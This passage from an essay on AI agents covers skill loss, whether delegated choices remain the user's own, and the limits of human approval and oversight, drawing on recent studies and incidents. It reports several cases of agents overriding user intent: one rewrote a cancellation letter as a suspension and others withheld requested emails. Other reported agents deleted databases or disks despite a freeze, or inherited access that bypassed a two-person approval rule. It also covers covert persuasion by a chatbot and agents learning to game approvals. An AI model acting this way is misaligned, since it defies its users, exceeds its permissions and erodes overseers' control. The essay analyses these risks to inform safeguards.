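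But a local loss can also keep someone from learning other skills, which Danaher doesn't consider. Liu and colleagues point out that children need fractions before they can do algebra. A girl whose software does all her fractions may be as clever as ever but unable to follow the next year's lessons. Nothing else that Danaher wanted to learn depended on his budgeting. His argument for tolerating local losses is therefore more convincing for adults' chores than for children's schoolwork.

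### What agents leave people to practise

Everyone in these studies still had to do part of the task. Even the programmers who let the chatbot write all their code had to tell it what they needed. Some participants spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions and reread the instructions while doing so, which may have taught them something. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than chatbots do, because using an agent takes less effort. They didn't test this, but it fits their finding that people who stayed mentally involved learned more.

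The more of a purchase people hand to an agent, the less practice they get at choosing for themselves. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that can recommend a refrigerator for a small flat. It collects product details from the web, considers the user's space, budget and favourite brands, and compares the options. A user who picks from that comparison has skipped the searching but still has to decide whether a bigger freezer is worth another $80. If she tells an agent to order the best one, she doesn't practise making that decision either. After a few years, she may have a new refrigerator, phone contract and insurance policy without having compared the options for any of them.

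People who delegate to an agent may also know less about their own affairs. *The Comprehension Gap* cites the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of a system it has to maintain. Something similar could happen in a household where an agent handles the bills. A couple might pass any test of their skill at comparing insurance policies and still not know who insures their boiler, because neither of them chose the company or read its letters.

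As long as the agent works, its user most needs to be able to judge what it has done. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, cites research suggesting that non-experts lack the grounding to judge AI's contributions at all. This makes the results of Shen and Tamkin's quiz more worrying, because participants were weak at finding faults, which anyone supervising AI-written code has to do.

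People can judge some things that they can't do themselves. A diner who has never cooked can tell that the soup is too salty. But many of an agent's choices are harder to judge because their results aren't immediately visible. A user whose agent picks his phone contract gets a bill every month. If an agent picks his pension fund, he may see nothing wrong for thirty years, and he will have no earlier warning if he no longer understands fund charges. Danaher's question about whether a task matters only for its results is therefore incomplete, because the user also needs to ask how soon he could recognise a bad result without the skill he is giving up.

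It is less clear how to keep this ability. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. The experiments suggest that it may help to ask the agent, before it signs the best contract, why it rejected the next-best one. This takes a minute or two and resembles what the highest-scoring programmers did. But there were only two of those programmers, and the question helps only if the user thinks about the answer.

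### The cost of having to cope alone

Danaher considers total disconnection rare, but an agent's user can be left without adequate help even when the internet works. The provider might triple its price, or lock his account after a mistaken fraud alert. It might replace the model he is used to with one that handles his errands badly. In Italy, a government decision cut off ChatGPT users' access.

An example with invented figures illustrates Danaher's test of likelihood and severity. Suppose an agent saves its user 40 hours a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that he will have to cope without it and spend 200 hours relearning, sorting out his affairs and correcting mistakes. The expected loss is 5% of 200, or 10 hours a year, so he gains 30 hours a year on average.

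| Yearly chance of having to cope alone | Expected cost | Average net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 hours | 38 hours gained |
| 5% | 10 hours | 30 hours gained |
| 10% | 20 hours | 20 hours gained |
| 20% | 40 hours | Nothing gained |
| 30% | 60 hours | 20 hours lost |

The break-even point is 40 divided by 200, or 20%. The same method can help him decide whether to stay in practice. Suppose doing a few errands himself would take 5 hours a year and cut the time he would need to cope alone from 200 hours to 80. At a 5% risk, this saves him 6 hours a year on average, so it is barely worth doing. At 1%, it saves 1.2 hours, so it is a waste of time, as Danaher suspected.

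The answer depends heavily on the 200 hours needed to cope without the agent, a figure that would change over time. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model, separates a person's unaided ability from the stock of AI-assisted work that they couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone. A user's ability can decline while that stock grows, so coping alone should take more time after ten years with an agent than after one. If it took 800 hours, a 5% risk of having to do so would cancel the whole gain.

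An average also doesn't show when the loss comes. In a typical run of twenty years, this user would be 40 hours ahead in nineteen years and 160 hours behind in one. Some people can cope with a year like that. But a user who loses his agent because he can't afford a higher price is probably short of money already, and Danaher thought such people had the most to gain from an assistant's help. If a large provider fails, the friends who might have helped him may be struggling with their own paperwork.

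The sum includes only the hours the user loses when the agent is gone. If he can no longer judge its work, he may also lose money while it is running, and one bad pension fund could cost him more than the agent ever saved. The sum also leaves out any pleasure he took in the task, and someone who enjoys hunting for bargains wouldn't count all 40 hours as a saving.

Finally, the sum counts the risk of a price rise and the loss of skill separately, but they affect each other. Suppose the user values his time at $20 an hour. If leaving the agent would take him 200 hours, he would pay up to $4,000 to stay. If he had kept in practice and could manage after 10 hours, he would pay at most $200. He could also avoid a price rise by moving to a rival agent, if switching were easy. A provider that can tell how badly its customers would manage alone has a reason to charge the more dependent ones more,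 so a skill can be worth keeping even if one never expects to use it.

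## Whether an agent's choices are still the user's own

A user who keeps all his skills can still end up with a phone contract he may not have chosen. Suppose he can compare networks as well as anyone, but he tells an agent to "get me a better mobile phone contract", goes to bed, and wakes up to a new one. He owes the monthly payments just as if he had picked the contract himself, but it is less clear that he chose it.

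### Raz's conditions, with an advisor and with an agent

If he uses an advisor, it might list three contracts: one for $25 a month, one for $40 with unlimited data, and one for $32 from the only network with a signal in his kitchen. He takes the $32 contract because he phones his daughter while he cooks. He meets Raz's first condition for autonomy, since he understands his reasons. He also meets the other two, adequate options and freedom from coercion and manipulation, as long as the list is fair.

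An agent finds the same three contracts and signs him up for the $25 one. Two different things could now count as his choice.

| Raz's condition | Asking the agent to find a contract | Taking the $25 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons he understands | He hates comparing tariffs, and the agent did well last year | He doesn't know why the agent picked it |
| Adequate options | He could have used a website, a shop or another agent | He never saw the other two contracts |
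| No coercion or manipulation | Nobody pressed him | Nobody pressed him, but somebody may have influenced the agent |

The user's decision to use the agent was autonomous by any reasonable standard, but he barely decided to accept the $25 contract, because he had accepted everything in advance. Danaher's point that people understand their own reasons for trusting an assistant therefore supports the claim that he chose the agent autonomously, but not that he chose the contract.

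### The case for delegation

People often let others decide for them without feeling that they have lost control of their lives. A taxi passenger chooses where to go and leaves the route to the driver. Having to approve every turn would give her no more control over her evening and would keep her from talking with a friend. A woman moving abroad may even let a relocation firm choose her flat without anyone thinking that the firm is running her life.

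Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), traces this idea to theories of organisation, in which people give up some direct control because they lack the attention, expertise or information to manage everything themselves. Having too many options is also a problem in itself, and Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes asking for help as an ordinary way to cope with it. On this view, autonomy means directing one's life, which doesn't require doing everything in it. A man who delegates reading tariffs so that he can spend Saturday with his daughter is still directing his life. Someone who stopped him for the sake of his autonomy would be overruling a choice he made knowingly.

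Survey evidence suggests that people consider what a task means to them before delegating it. Wheeler and colleagues found that respondents wanted less automation when they thought it would make an activity less fulfilling, and more when they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas of life but did not independently predict what people would delegate. The researchers give the example of an imaginary woman, Maya, who taps to approve a cheaper flight and a reply to her landlord but hesitates when the same agent offers to write up her therapy journal or negotiate her pay.

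Someone who draws that line is using her autonomy just as defenders of delegation describe. The survey's tasks were hypothetical, though, and people may draw the line elsewhere when they are tired and the agent has worked well for a year.

### What a goal leaves open

The taxi comparison works because the passenger cares about reaching the restaurant, not about the streets on the way. A better phone contract is a less definite goal. The user asked for one without saying whether a signal in the kitchen was worth $7 a month. That was the only hard part of the decision, and the agent settled it by deciding what "better" meant.

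A careful human representative would face the same problem and probably call the client. A relocation firm, for example, asks its client whether she minds stairs. Human representatives often hand small parts of a decision back to the client in this way, so an agent that never asks has more discretion than most of them get. In *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock (2026) likewise argue that agents affect human autonomy more than earlier AI did because they can act so broadly.

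Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if the user decides which activities to hand over and on what terms, and can later change or withdraw the agent's authority. Merely using a product or accepting its general conditions doesn't give the agent that authority. Being able to withdraw it only partly helps a man who told his agent ten years ago to find him something better, since he won't cancel an instruction he has forgotten giving.

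In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed how people reacted when an agent went further than they wanted. Twenty computer science students used the OpenClaw agent for five tasks, such as finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule, and drafting and sending an email to a professor. Students trusted the agent least on the email task, rating their trust 3.1 on a five-point scale, and this was also where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes, but students could verify the answer, and they reacted less strongly.

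Students regretted actions that the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The task called for sending the email, so the students had authorised the goal and, in a sense, the act, but not those words to that professor. The study was small, and because it used a test email account, real embarrassment might produce stronger feelings.

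*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, similarly recommends that designers separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. For example, an agent may have permission to sign phone contracts in general but sign one the user didn't ask for.

The two sides can agree about many cases. The agent's choice is also the user's, much as a taxi's route is the passenger's, when the instruction settles everything the user cares about. But if the instruction leaves some of that open, the user has only agreed to accept the agent's decision, which is different from choosing it himself. People sometimes have good reason to agree to that.

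### Software agents in 1997

Computer scientists and philosophers were already considering this problem in the 1990s, when "software agents" mostly sorted email and news. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), Friedman and Nissenbaum noted that their field judged agents by competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. They proposed adding the user's autonomy as a criterion.

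*User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998) restates an earlier framework in which an autonomous person acts on her own decisions, guided by her own reasons, desires and goals, and chooses both her goals and the means to them. According to this framework, software can undermine autonomy in four ways.

| Problem | Friedman's example | How a phone-contract agent could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | A video-conferencing workstation has no simple switch for the microphone | The user can't rule out a network he dislikes |
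| Too much complexity | Users must remember long sequences of key presses | He can rule it out, but only through a maze of settings |
| Hidden workings | A mail filter deletes messages without showing on what basis | He can't see which contracts it rejected, or why |
| Misrepresentation | The packaging describes the software inaccurately | It claims to search the whole market but searches six networks |

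Friedman argues that the problem remains even when the mail filter works very well, because its user can't tell whether it is applying her principles or others that happen to give similar results. Some designers had tried to help by having an agent cite an earlier situation in which it made the same recommendation, but Friedman objects that this leaves the rule hidden. Today's agents can write much more fluent explanations, but the user still needs some way to check them, such as the list of rejected contracts.

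The requirement that people determine the means looks too strict if it applies to every step, since even a taxi passenger leaves some steps to the driver. Friedman's cases suggest a looser reading. One concerned software for teaching US Navy students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences worked, but the Navy wanted everybody to learn the same one, because crews rotate and a fixed routine is safer under stress. Friedman also accepts that safety can justify limits on users' autonomy, and that giving up control over small matters can increase control over larger ones. The user should decide whether a particular step is a small matter, and he can't do that if he doesn't know the agent took it.

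### The veto and the verdict

Danaher relies on two safeguards for users' autonomy. Users can refuse what an assistant recommends, and they can judge for themselves whether following the recommendation made them happy. Both safeguards depend on the user knowing something about the alternatives.

Suppose the agent asks for approval before it signs the $25 contract. The user can refuse, but he can't ask for the contract that would give him a signal in the kitchen, because he doesn't know it exists. He will probably approve, since $25 is less than he pays now. A month later he is happy with the lower bill. He is the best judge of whether he is happy, but he doesn't know whether he would have been happier paying $7 more for the other contract. If the agent chose the $25 contract because somebody paid the agent's provider, he is less likely to find out because he is satisfied.

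One experiment tested a veto directly, though with a letter instead of a contract. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 American adults manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. Each worked with an AI assistant to write a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, participants instructed the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment. Yang scripted all the assistant's replies, and in one version it produced a letter that only suspended the investment. The screen showed the full letter but didn't mark the change. Participants could send the letter, ask for revisions or hold it back.

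| How the assistant responded | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Wrote a suspension instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Three-quarters of the people who received the wrong letter approved it, although they could have vetoed it. They also rated their assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than people whose assistant had obeyed rated theirs. Open resistance from the assistant led more people to send nothing, but everyone who sent a letter sent the one they had asked for.

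The results also raise doubts about relying on the user's verdict. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they had wanted to suspend, while 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Some of the 34 may have noticed the change and liked it. Even among people whose assistant obeyed, 43% later said they would prefer to suspend, so many participants were wavering anyway. Others may have come to favour suspension because they had already sent the letter. Yang asked only after the letter had gone, so nobody can tell these groups apart. If an assistant's action can change what its user says he wanted, his later approval is weak evidence that the action was his choice.

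The substituted letter was plausible. In a separate test, Yang had six language models help a founder prepare to take a company public. After ten rounds the founder decided to stay private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision. Forty-five withheld the email, and 36 contained one that announced a pause or delay. The mere presence of an earlier conversation seems to cause this. In another scenario, about an employee's job, five of the models wrote all 130 messages Yang requested when there was no history, but when there was one, the six models withheld 73 of 270. Lang worried that a personalised advisor would keep following its user's old values, and models in Yang's test kept to an old plan in a letter that the user was about to send.

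Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user about any important departure from the request, separately from the document itself, and get explicit approval for it. The user would then know what there was to veto. But the participants whose assistant first asked whether they wanted its view sent far fewer letters than those whose assistant obeyed, so even a polite question can stop people from doing what they had decided to do.

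### Koralus's dilemma

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus describes a dilemma behind all these cases. If people refuse AI help, the number and difficulty of modern choices will overwhelm them, and they will lose agency, the ability to act effectively. If they accept it, somebody else may shape their choices, and they will lose autonomy, an outcome he calls "autocomplete for life".

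A common reply is that somebody always shapes people's choices. An employer, for example, must either enrol staff in the pension plan unless they opt out or leave them out unless they opt in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that nudges are inevitable, and Danaher similarly says that no way of presenting options is neutral. Koralus thinks that people always choose in some setting, but that it doesn't follow that somebody must design the setting to move them towards a particular option. Many old towns have a layout that nobody planned, so it would be odd to say that town planning is inevitable because towns have layouts. He adds that the wording of the options makes little difference to many choices.

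His example of a bad influence is a food delivery app. A man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would choose the same after an hour's thought. The app shows him what is most popular in his area today, and he orders that instead because he feels a pang at missing out. He has acted on a reason he would reject on reflection, even though nobody lied to him or removed an option.

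Koralus therefore counts a judgement as a person's own if it would survive the questions that she, and others who care about the truth of the matter, would think relevant. He calls this state "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. She doesn't have to ask all the questions, which would take too long. His remedy is an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main difficulties with her view and doesn't mind if she ends up disagreeing.

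A tutor can help a user resist manipulation, but it does little for one who is overloaded, like the user who went to bed and did not want a tutorial on phone tariffs. Koralus's best response is the example of a woman who stocks her fridge with care, so that on a busy evening she can eat whatever is in it and still be making choices she would stand by. She couldn't do this if she had filled it with cake and champagne. A user could similarly think about what he wants from a phone contract and then let the agent choose among those that qualify.

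The harder problem is knowing whether an assistant is asking questions to help the user think or to sell him something. "Have you thought about the signal in your kitchen?" is a good question for this user, but a mobile operator with a mast next door would also want him to hear it. Koralus recognises that asking questions isn't enough and that the system must itself be trying to find the truth. He also wants it to be private, secure and under the user's control. But the user can't tell from the questions what the system is trying to do, so he again has to rely on the provider.

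### Predicting what a patient would want

Medical ethicists have argued for years about whether a forecast can stand in for a choice. When a patient can no longer decide about her own treatment, doctors often ask a relative to decide as she would have. Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys and facts such as a patient's age and sex to estimate what she would choose.

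Critics objected that predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people would not respect her autonomy, even if the prediction were accurate. Suppose the method predicts that a retired teacher would refuse a ventilator because most women like her would. She may have had reasons of her own, perhaps a grandchild due in March, that the prediction ignores. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version meant to answer this objection by training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, so that the prediction rests on her own values.

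Earp and colleagues have not yet completed a prototype. Two of their critics, Starke and Jox, have built something similar with other methods. It predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which is at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. In another study, a model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers after two weeks. It would be odd to demand perfect accuracy, since people don't reliably predict themselves.

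Checking a forecast of what a real patient would want is much harder. She can't confirm it while she is incapacitated, or ever if doctors withhold treatment and she dies. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people with imaginary cases, and comparing the predictors' accuracy with that of relatives who face the same test. They present this as the best available approximation, which seems right for patients who can't speak.

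That justification doesn't extend to the phone contract, because the user is only asleep and can answer a question at breakfast. An agent that forecasts his wishes to avoid interrupting him has a much weaker excuse than a doctor at a bedside. Even an accurate forecast isn't a decision by the user. If a man's brother correctly guesses how he will vote and fills in the ballot for him, the man hasn't voted. Few people would feel as strongly about a brand of washing powder, so forecasts are acceptable for many errands, but they are least acceptable where people care about deciding for themselves.

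Two other ethicists, Ballantyne and Style, have suggested a better use of the predictor, which is to draft an advance directive, a document setting out future treatment wishes, while the patient is still well enough to read and correct it. This would save her some work and leave the decision to her. A phone-contract agent could similarly draft a short list of its user's likely preferences and let him edit it before the old contract runs out.

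### Changing minds and changing contracts

People seldom ask a chatbot outright to make their political decisions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The figures leave out people who ask a question without seeking a recommendation and adopt whatever view comes with the answer.

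Velez and colleagues tested that possibility in an experiment with 3,160 registered voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

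| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change in overall attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that contained one | 212 words |

The single percentage point is too small to distinguish from zero, though the change in overall attitude was statistically significant. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they didn't seem any more persuaded. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly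 more biased and was less keen to keep using it.

This is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into other conversations, especially since the researchers picked an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. But they told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company could train a more persuasive one. A determined effort might therefore have more effect, though it would also be easier to notice.

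The experiment is much weaker evidence about agents, because covert persuasion failed at two steps that an agent can skip. A chatbot has to find an occasion to make its argument, and then the user has to accept it. An agent that chooses phone contracts gets its occasion when the user asks for a contract, and it can sign him up with network B without changing his opinion that the network is terrible.

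Yang's experiment is closer to steering through action, and 75% of people in it sent a letter they hadn't asked for, compared with an effect of 1 percentage point in Velez and colleagues' study. But the two figures measure different things. Velez and colleagues followed people's real opinions for weeks, while Yang's participants spent about a quarter of an hour on an imaginary investment and risked none of their own money. Yang's experiment also doesn't establish that steering through action is harder to notice, because its groups of about 60 people were too small to detect a change in suspicion as small as the one Velez and colleagues found. The two experiments do support the claim that an agent can affect what people do without first changing what they believe.

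### Defaults for millions of people

A provider that wanted ten million users to support basic income would have to argue with them, and would probably persuade few. If the same users let its agent choose their phone contracts, the provider could move many of them to another network by changing a default. Users would also be less likely to notice this kind of influence. When the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025, the claims were hard to miss. But if a provider slightly changed how its agent judges which contract is better, each user would see only an ordinary phone contract.

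Even a sensible default can have large effects. If the default is the lowest price, people who would have weighed price against signal differently all move towards the cheapest network. The other networks then cut their prices and spend less on masts in villages. Reception in the countryside gets worse, although no user chose that and perhaps nobody at the provider did either.

Koralus worries most that such defaults will weaken a society's ability to learn. Markets and science correct their mistakes because many people try different things and see what happens. If everyone's agent relies on the same picture of the world, fewer people will try the options that picture rules out. Sellers also gain more from learning to exploit criteria that all agents share. Personalising the defaults would make them as hard to expose as hypernudges, whereas everybody can see and debate a government's warning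 label on sugary drinks.

Danaher replies that churches and states shaped the choices of whole populations long before computers did. The comparison favours the providers more than he says in one respect, because medieval Europeans could be punished for leaving the Church, while a user who dislikes his agent can try another. But a congregation heard the same sermon and could discuss it afterwards. The preacher also had to persuade people to act. A villager who thought little of the Friday fast could eat meat at home. An agent that observed the fast on his behalf would leave meat out of his Friday order, and he might never realise that someone had decided this.

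Danaher hopes to hold a few well-known companies responsible, which depends on outsiders being able to find out what the companies have done. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension plan tells them which fund it has put them in, and anyone who disagrees can move their money. A provider could just as easily publish the criteria its agent uses to pick a "better" contract when the user hasn't given any, and let the user change them before the agent signs.

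## Who controls an agent and who answers for it

Users have some control in advance if they can change an agent's criteria before it signs a contract. They also need a way to stop it while it is working, and if they can't, someone has to repair the damage. In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent from the software firm Replit on a live system. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted the database his business was running on. It then reported that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

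The founder had given a clear order, and the agent's report shows that the order was available to it. But he had typed it, like every other instruction. As Wang and colleagues explain, a model weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, so the prohibition is only a request. If the agent's password had allowed it only to read the database, it could not have deleted anything, however it weighed the order.

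### The approval problem

Many products rely on a different safeguard, in which the agent stops and asks before it acts. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 steps right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so it makes at least one mistake in about 18% of such tasks.

| Steps in the task | At least one mistake, if each step is 99% reliable | At least one mistake, if each step is 99.9% reliable |
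|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

Real mistakes are not independent. One misread minus sign can spoil every later step, and an agent that checks its own work may correct some errors before they matter. But the calculation shows why even a very reliable agent needs some check on a long task.

If a user gives an agent ten 20-step tasks a week and approves every step, he will see 200 requests a week, of which two on average will be wrong. By the time a bad one arrives, he may have approved a hundred good ones and stopped reading them. If the agent asks only once, at the end of each task, he has ten requests to read, but by then the agent may have signed one contract and cancelled another.

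*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts on eight Reddit forums and identified 6,623 complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. In 276 of these, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on. People post about what annoys them, so these figures don't show how often either problem occurs.

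The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of such failures. The failures they rated most serious were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this, because people who had never experienced a particular failure rated it harder to notice than people who had. If the ratings are right, though, asking users for approval works worst for the most serious failures, because users can't refuse a mistake they haven't noticed.

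### The case against full autonomy

One response is to limit how independent agents can become. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much the model controls the program it runs in:

- The model produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next.
- It chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out.
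- It chooses a tool and how to use it.
- It decides which steps to take, and when to stop.
- It writes new code and runs it.

Only a system at the last level is fully autonomous, which the researchers define as being able to write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They compare the levels on 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Some benefits, such as efficiency, also grow, but the researchers find no clear benefit in moving to full autonomy. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

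The false alarm is a good argument for keeping people involved, but the people in that case had a second source of information, which someone who sees only an agent's summary of its own work does not have.

The definition also depends heavily on what counts as a "constraint". Coding agents write and run code, usually within limits that somebody has set. The Replit founder had set a limit, but nothing enforced it. If a typed instruction counts as a constraint, his agent was under control when it deleted the database, which can't be what Mitchell and colleagues mean. Their position makes most sense as a demand for limits that the software can't override. Even that would not stop an agent from choosing the wrong phone contract, because it can do so without writing new code.

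### Supervisors who stop paying attention

Mitchell and colleagues prefer agents that leave people some control. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents wears away people's ability to exercise that control.

This argument builds on Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people less prepared to step in. Someone who supervises an agent has to understand its plan, judge each step and foresee the consequences, all at the agent's pace and while trying to get something done. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

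The three researchers suggest that training could make this worse. If a company trains its agent to treat approvals as success, the agent will learn to produce whatever gets approved. Tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so later versions will write more of them, and users will have even less reason to look closely.

This feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper offers no measurements of it and relies partly on the essay-writing study of brain activity, which is weak evidence of lasting decline. The evidence that supervision lapses is better. Three-quarters of the people in Yang's experiment approved a letter they hadn't asked for. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last journey, which ended when the car drove under a lorry, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes. His hands were on the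 wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's.
- The agent offers a choice of options instead of asking for a yes or no.
- It groups related actions so that users can review them together.
- Employers plant known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them.
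- Reviewers take breaks, change tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Nobody reviews work that they would benefit from approving.

The last three suit a workplace better than a home. A man changing his phone contract has no employer to give him a break, and he benefits from approving because he wants the job finished. But he could easily write down "signal in the kitchen, under $35" before he sees the agent's choice, and then compare the $25 contract with what he wrote.

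Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference doesn't show that people can't adapt, but it does mean that they will make their early mistakes with real money and files.

### Delegation with limits

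Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, are more hopeful in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They think people can stay in charge if they hand over tasks the way a well-run organisation does, with clear roles, limited authority and someone accountable for the result. They don't defend unlimited agents, and they say that people may never choose to trust software with moral decisions.

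Their main idea is to match the supervision to the task. A task needs more of it if failure would be serious, if nobody can undo the result, or if the result is hard to check. Where a task is too vague to check, they would split it into smaller parts until someone can check each one. For the phone contract, their approach might look like this:

| Step | Can the user reverse it? | A suitable control |
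|---|---|---|
| Gather offers | Yes | None, beyond keeping the list |
| Choose | Yes, until the agent signs | Show the two best alternatives |
| Accept the new contract | Perhaps, within a cooling-off period | Ask first, and show the full terms |
| Cancel the old contract | Often not | Wait until the new one works, then ask |
| Pay the fees | With difficulty | Allow one payment to one company, up to a fixed sum |

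The user has to approve the two steps out of five that commit him. Tomašev and colleagues want approvals to take some effort when the stakes are high, for example by requiring the user to give a reason. They would let routine steps proceed without interruption, because people who receive constant alarms stop responding to them.

Limiting an agent's permissions can provide much of the remaining control. For a sensitive task, the agent would get access only to what it needs, and only until the task was finished. If it delegated part of the task to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Under these limits, an agent working during the founder's freeze would have had no permission to change the database, so he would not have had to rely on it to obey.

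Nobody has shown that this design works on a large scale. Parts of it depend on markets where agents bid for tasks under automatically enforced contracts, which ordinary users don't have. It also assumes that somebody can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous, and that whoever grants a permission knows everything it allows. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's temporary files, which sounds harmless, and deleted everything on one part of the user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. In another, a coding agent working on a routine task used an access key that the company had issued for managing web addresses. The key also allowed deletions, and the agent erased the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

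Careful checking also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, leaving poorer users to rely on unchecked agents, and they want a minimum standard of reliability for everyone.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both reject agents without limits, and both recommend asking people only about decisions that matter. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better tools will keep people alert when they review those decisions, and the evidence on approvals supports that doubt. The strongest parts of the DeepMind proposal are therefore the ones that work when nobody is paying attention, such as narrow permissions and spending limits. A separate backup would have helped the founder in the Replit case for the same reason.

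### What 695 incidents show

Wang and colleagues studied what goes wrong in practice. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for cases involving agents, using product names, the databases' own tags and words in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent or the harm did not arise between an agent and the people dealing with it. They use "agent" broadly, so the remaining 695 include many chatbots.

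They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also separated the 453 cases in which a person took part in each of the system's actions from the 242 in which the system took the lead.

| What went wrong | Person involved throughout | System took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| People didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
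| People couldn't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| The user couldn't see what the system was doing | 19 | 19 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| It went beyond what the user had asked for | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
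| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Its behaviour drifted over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| The user came to depend on it in an unhealthy way | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of independence, but they took different forms. A user can dispute a chatbot's false claim or close the window, but an agent that makes a mistake has often already changed something. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days. That was a serious failure to fix the error, but Microsoft could in principle still remove the claim, whereas most of the Antigravity user's files were permanently lost.

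Approval rules can also fail when an agent is given a person's access. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. Its Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's high-level access, which let it bypass the rule. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

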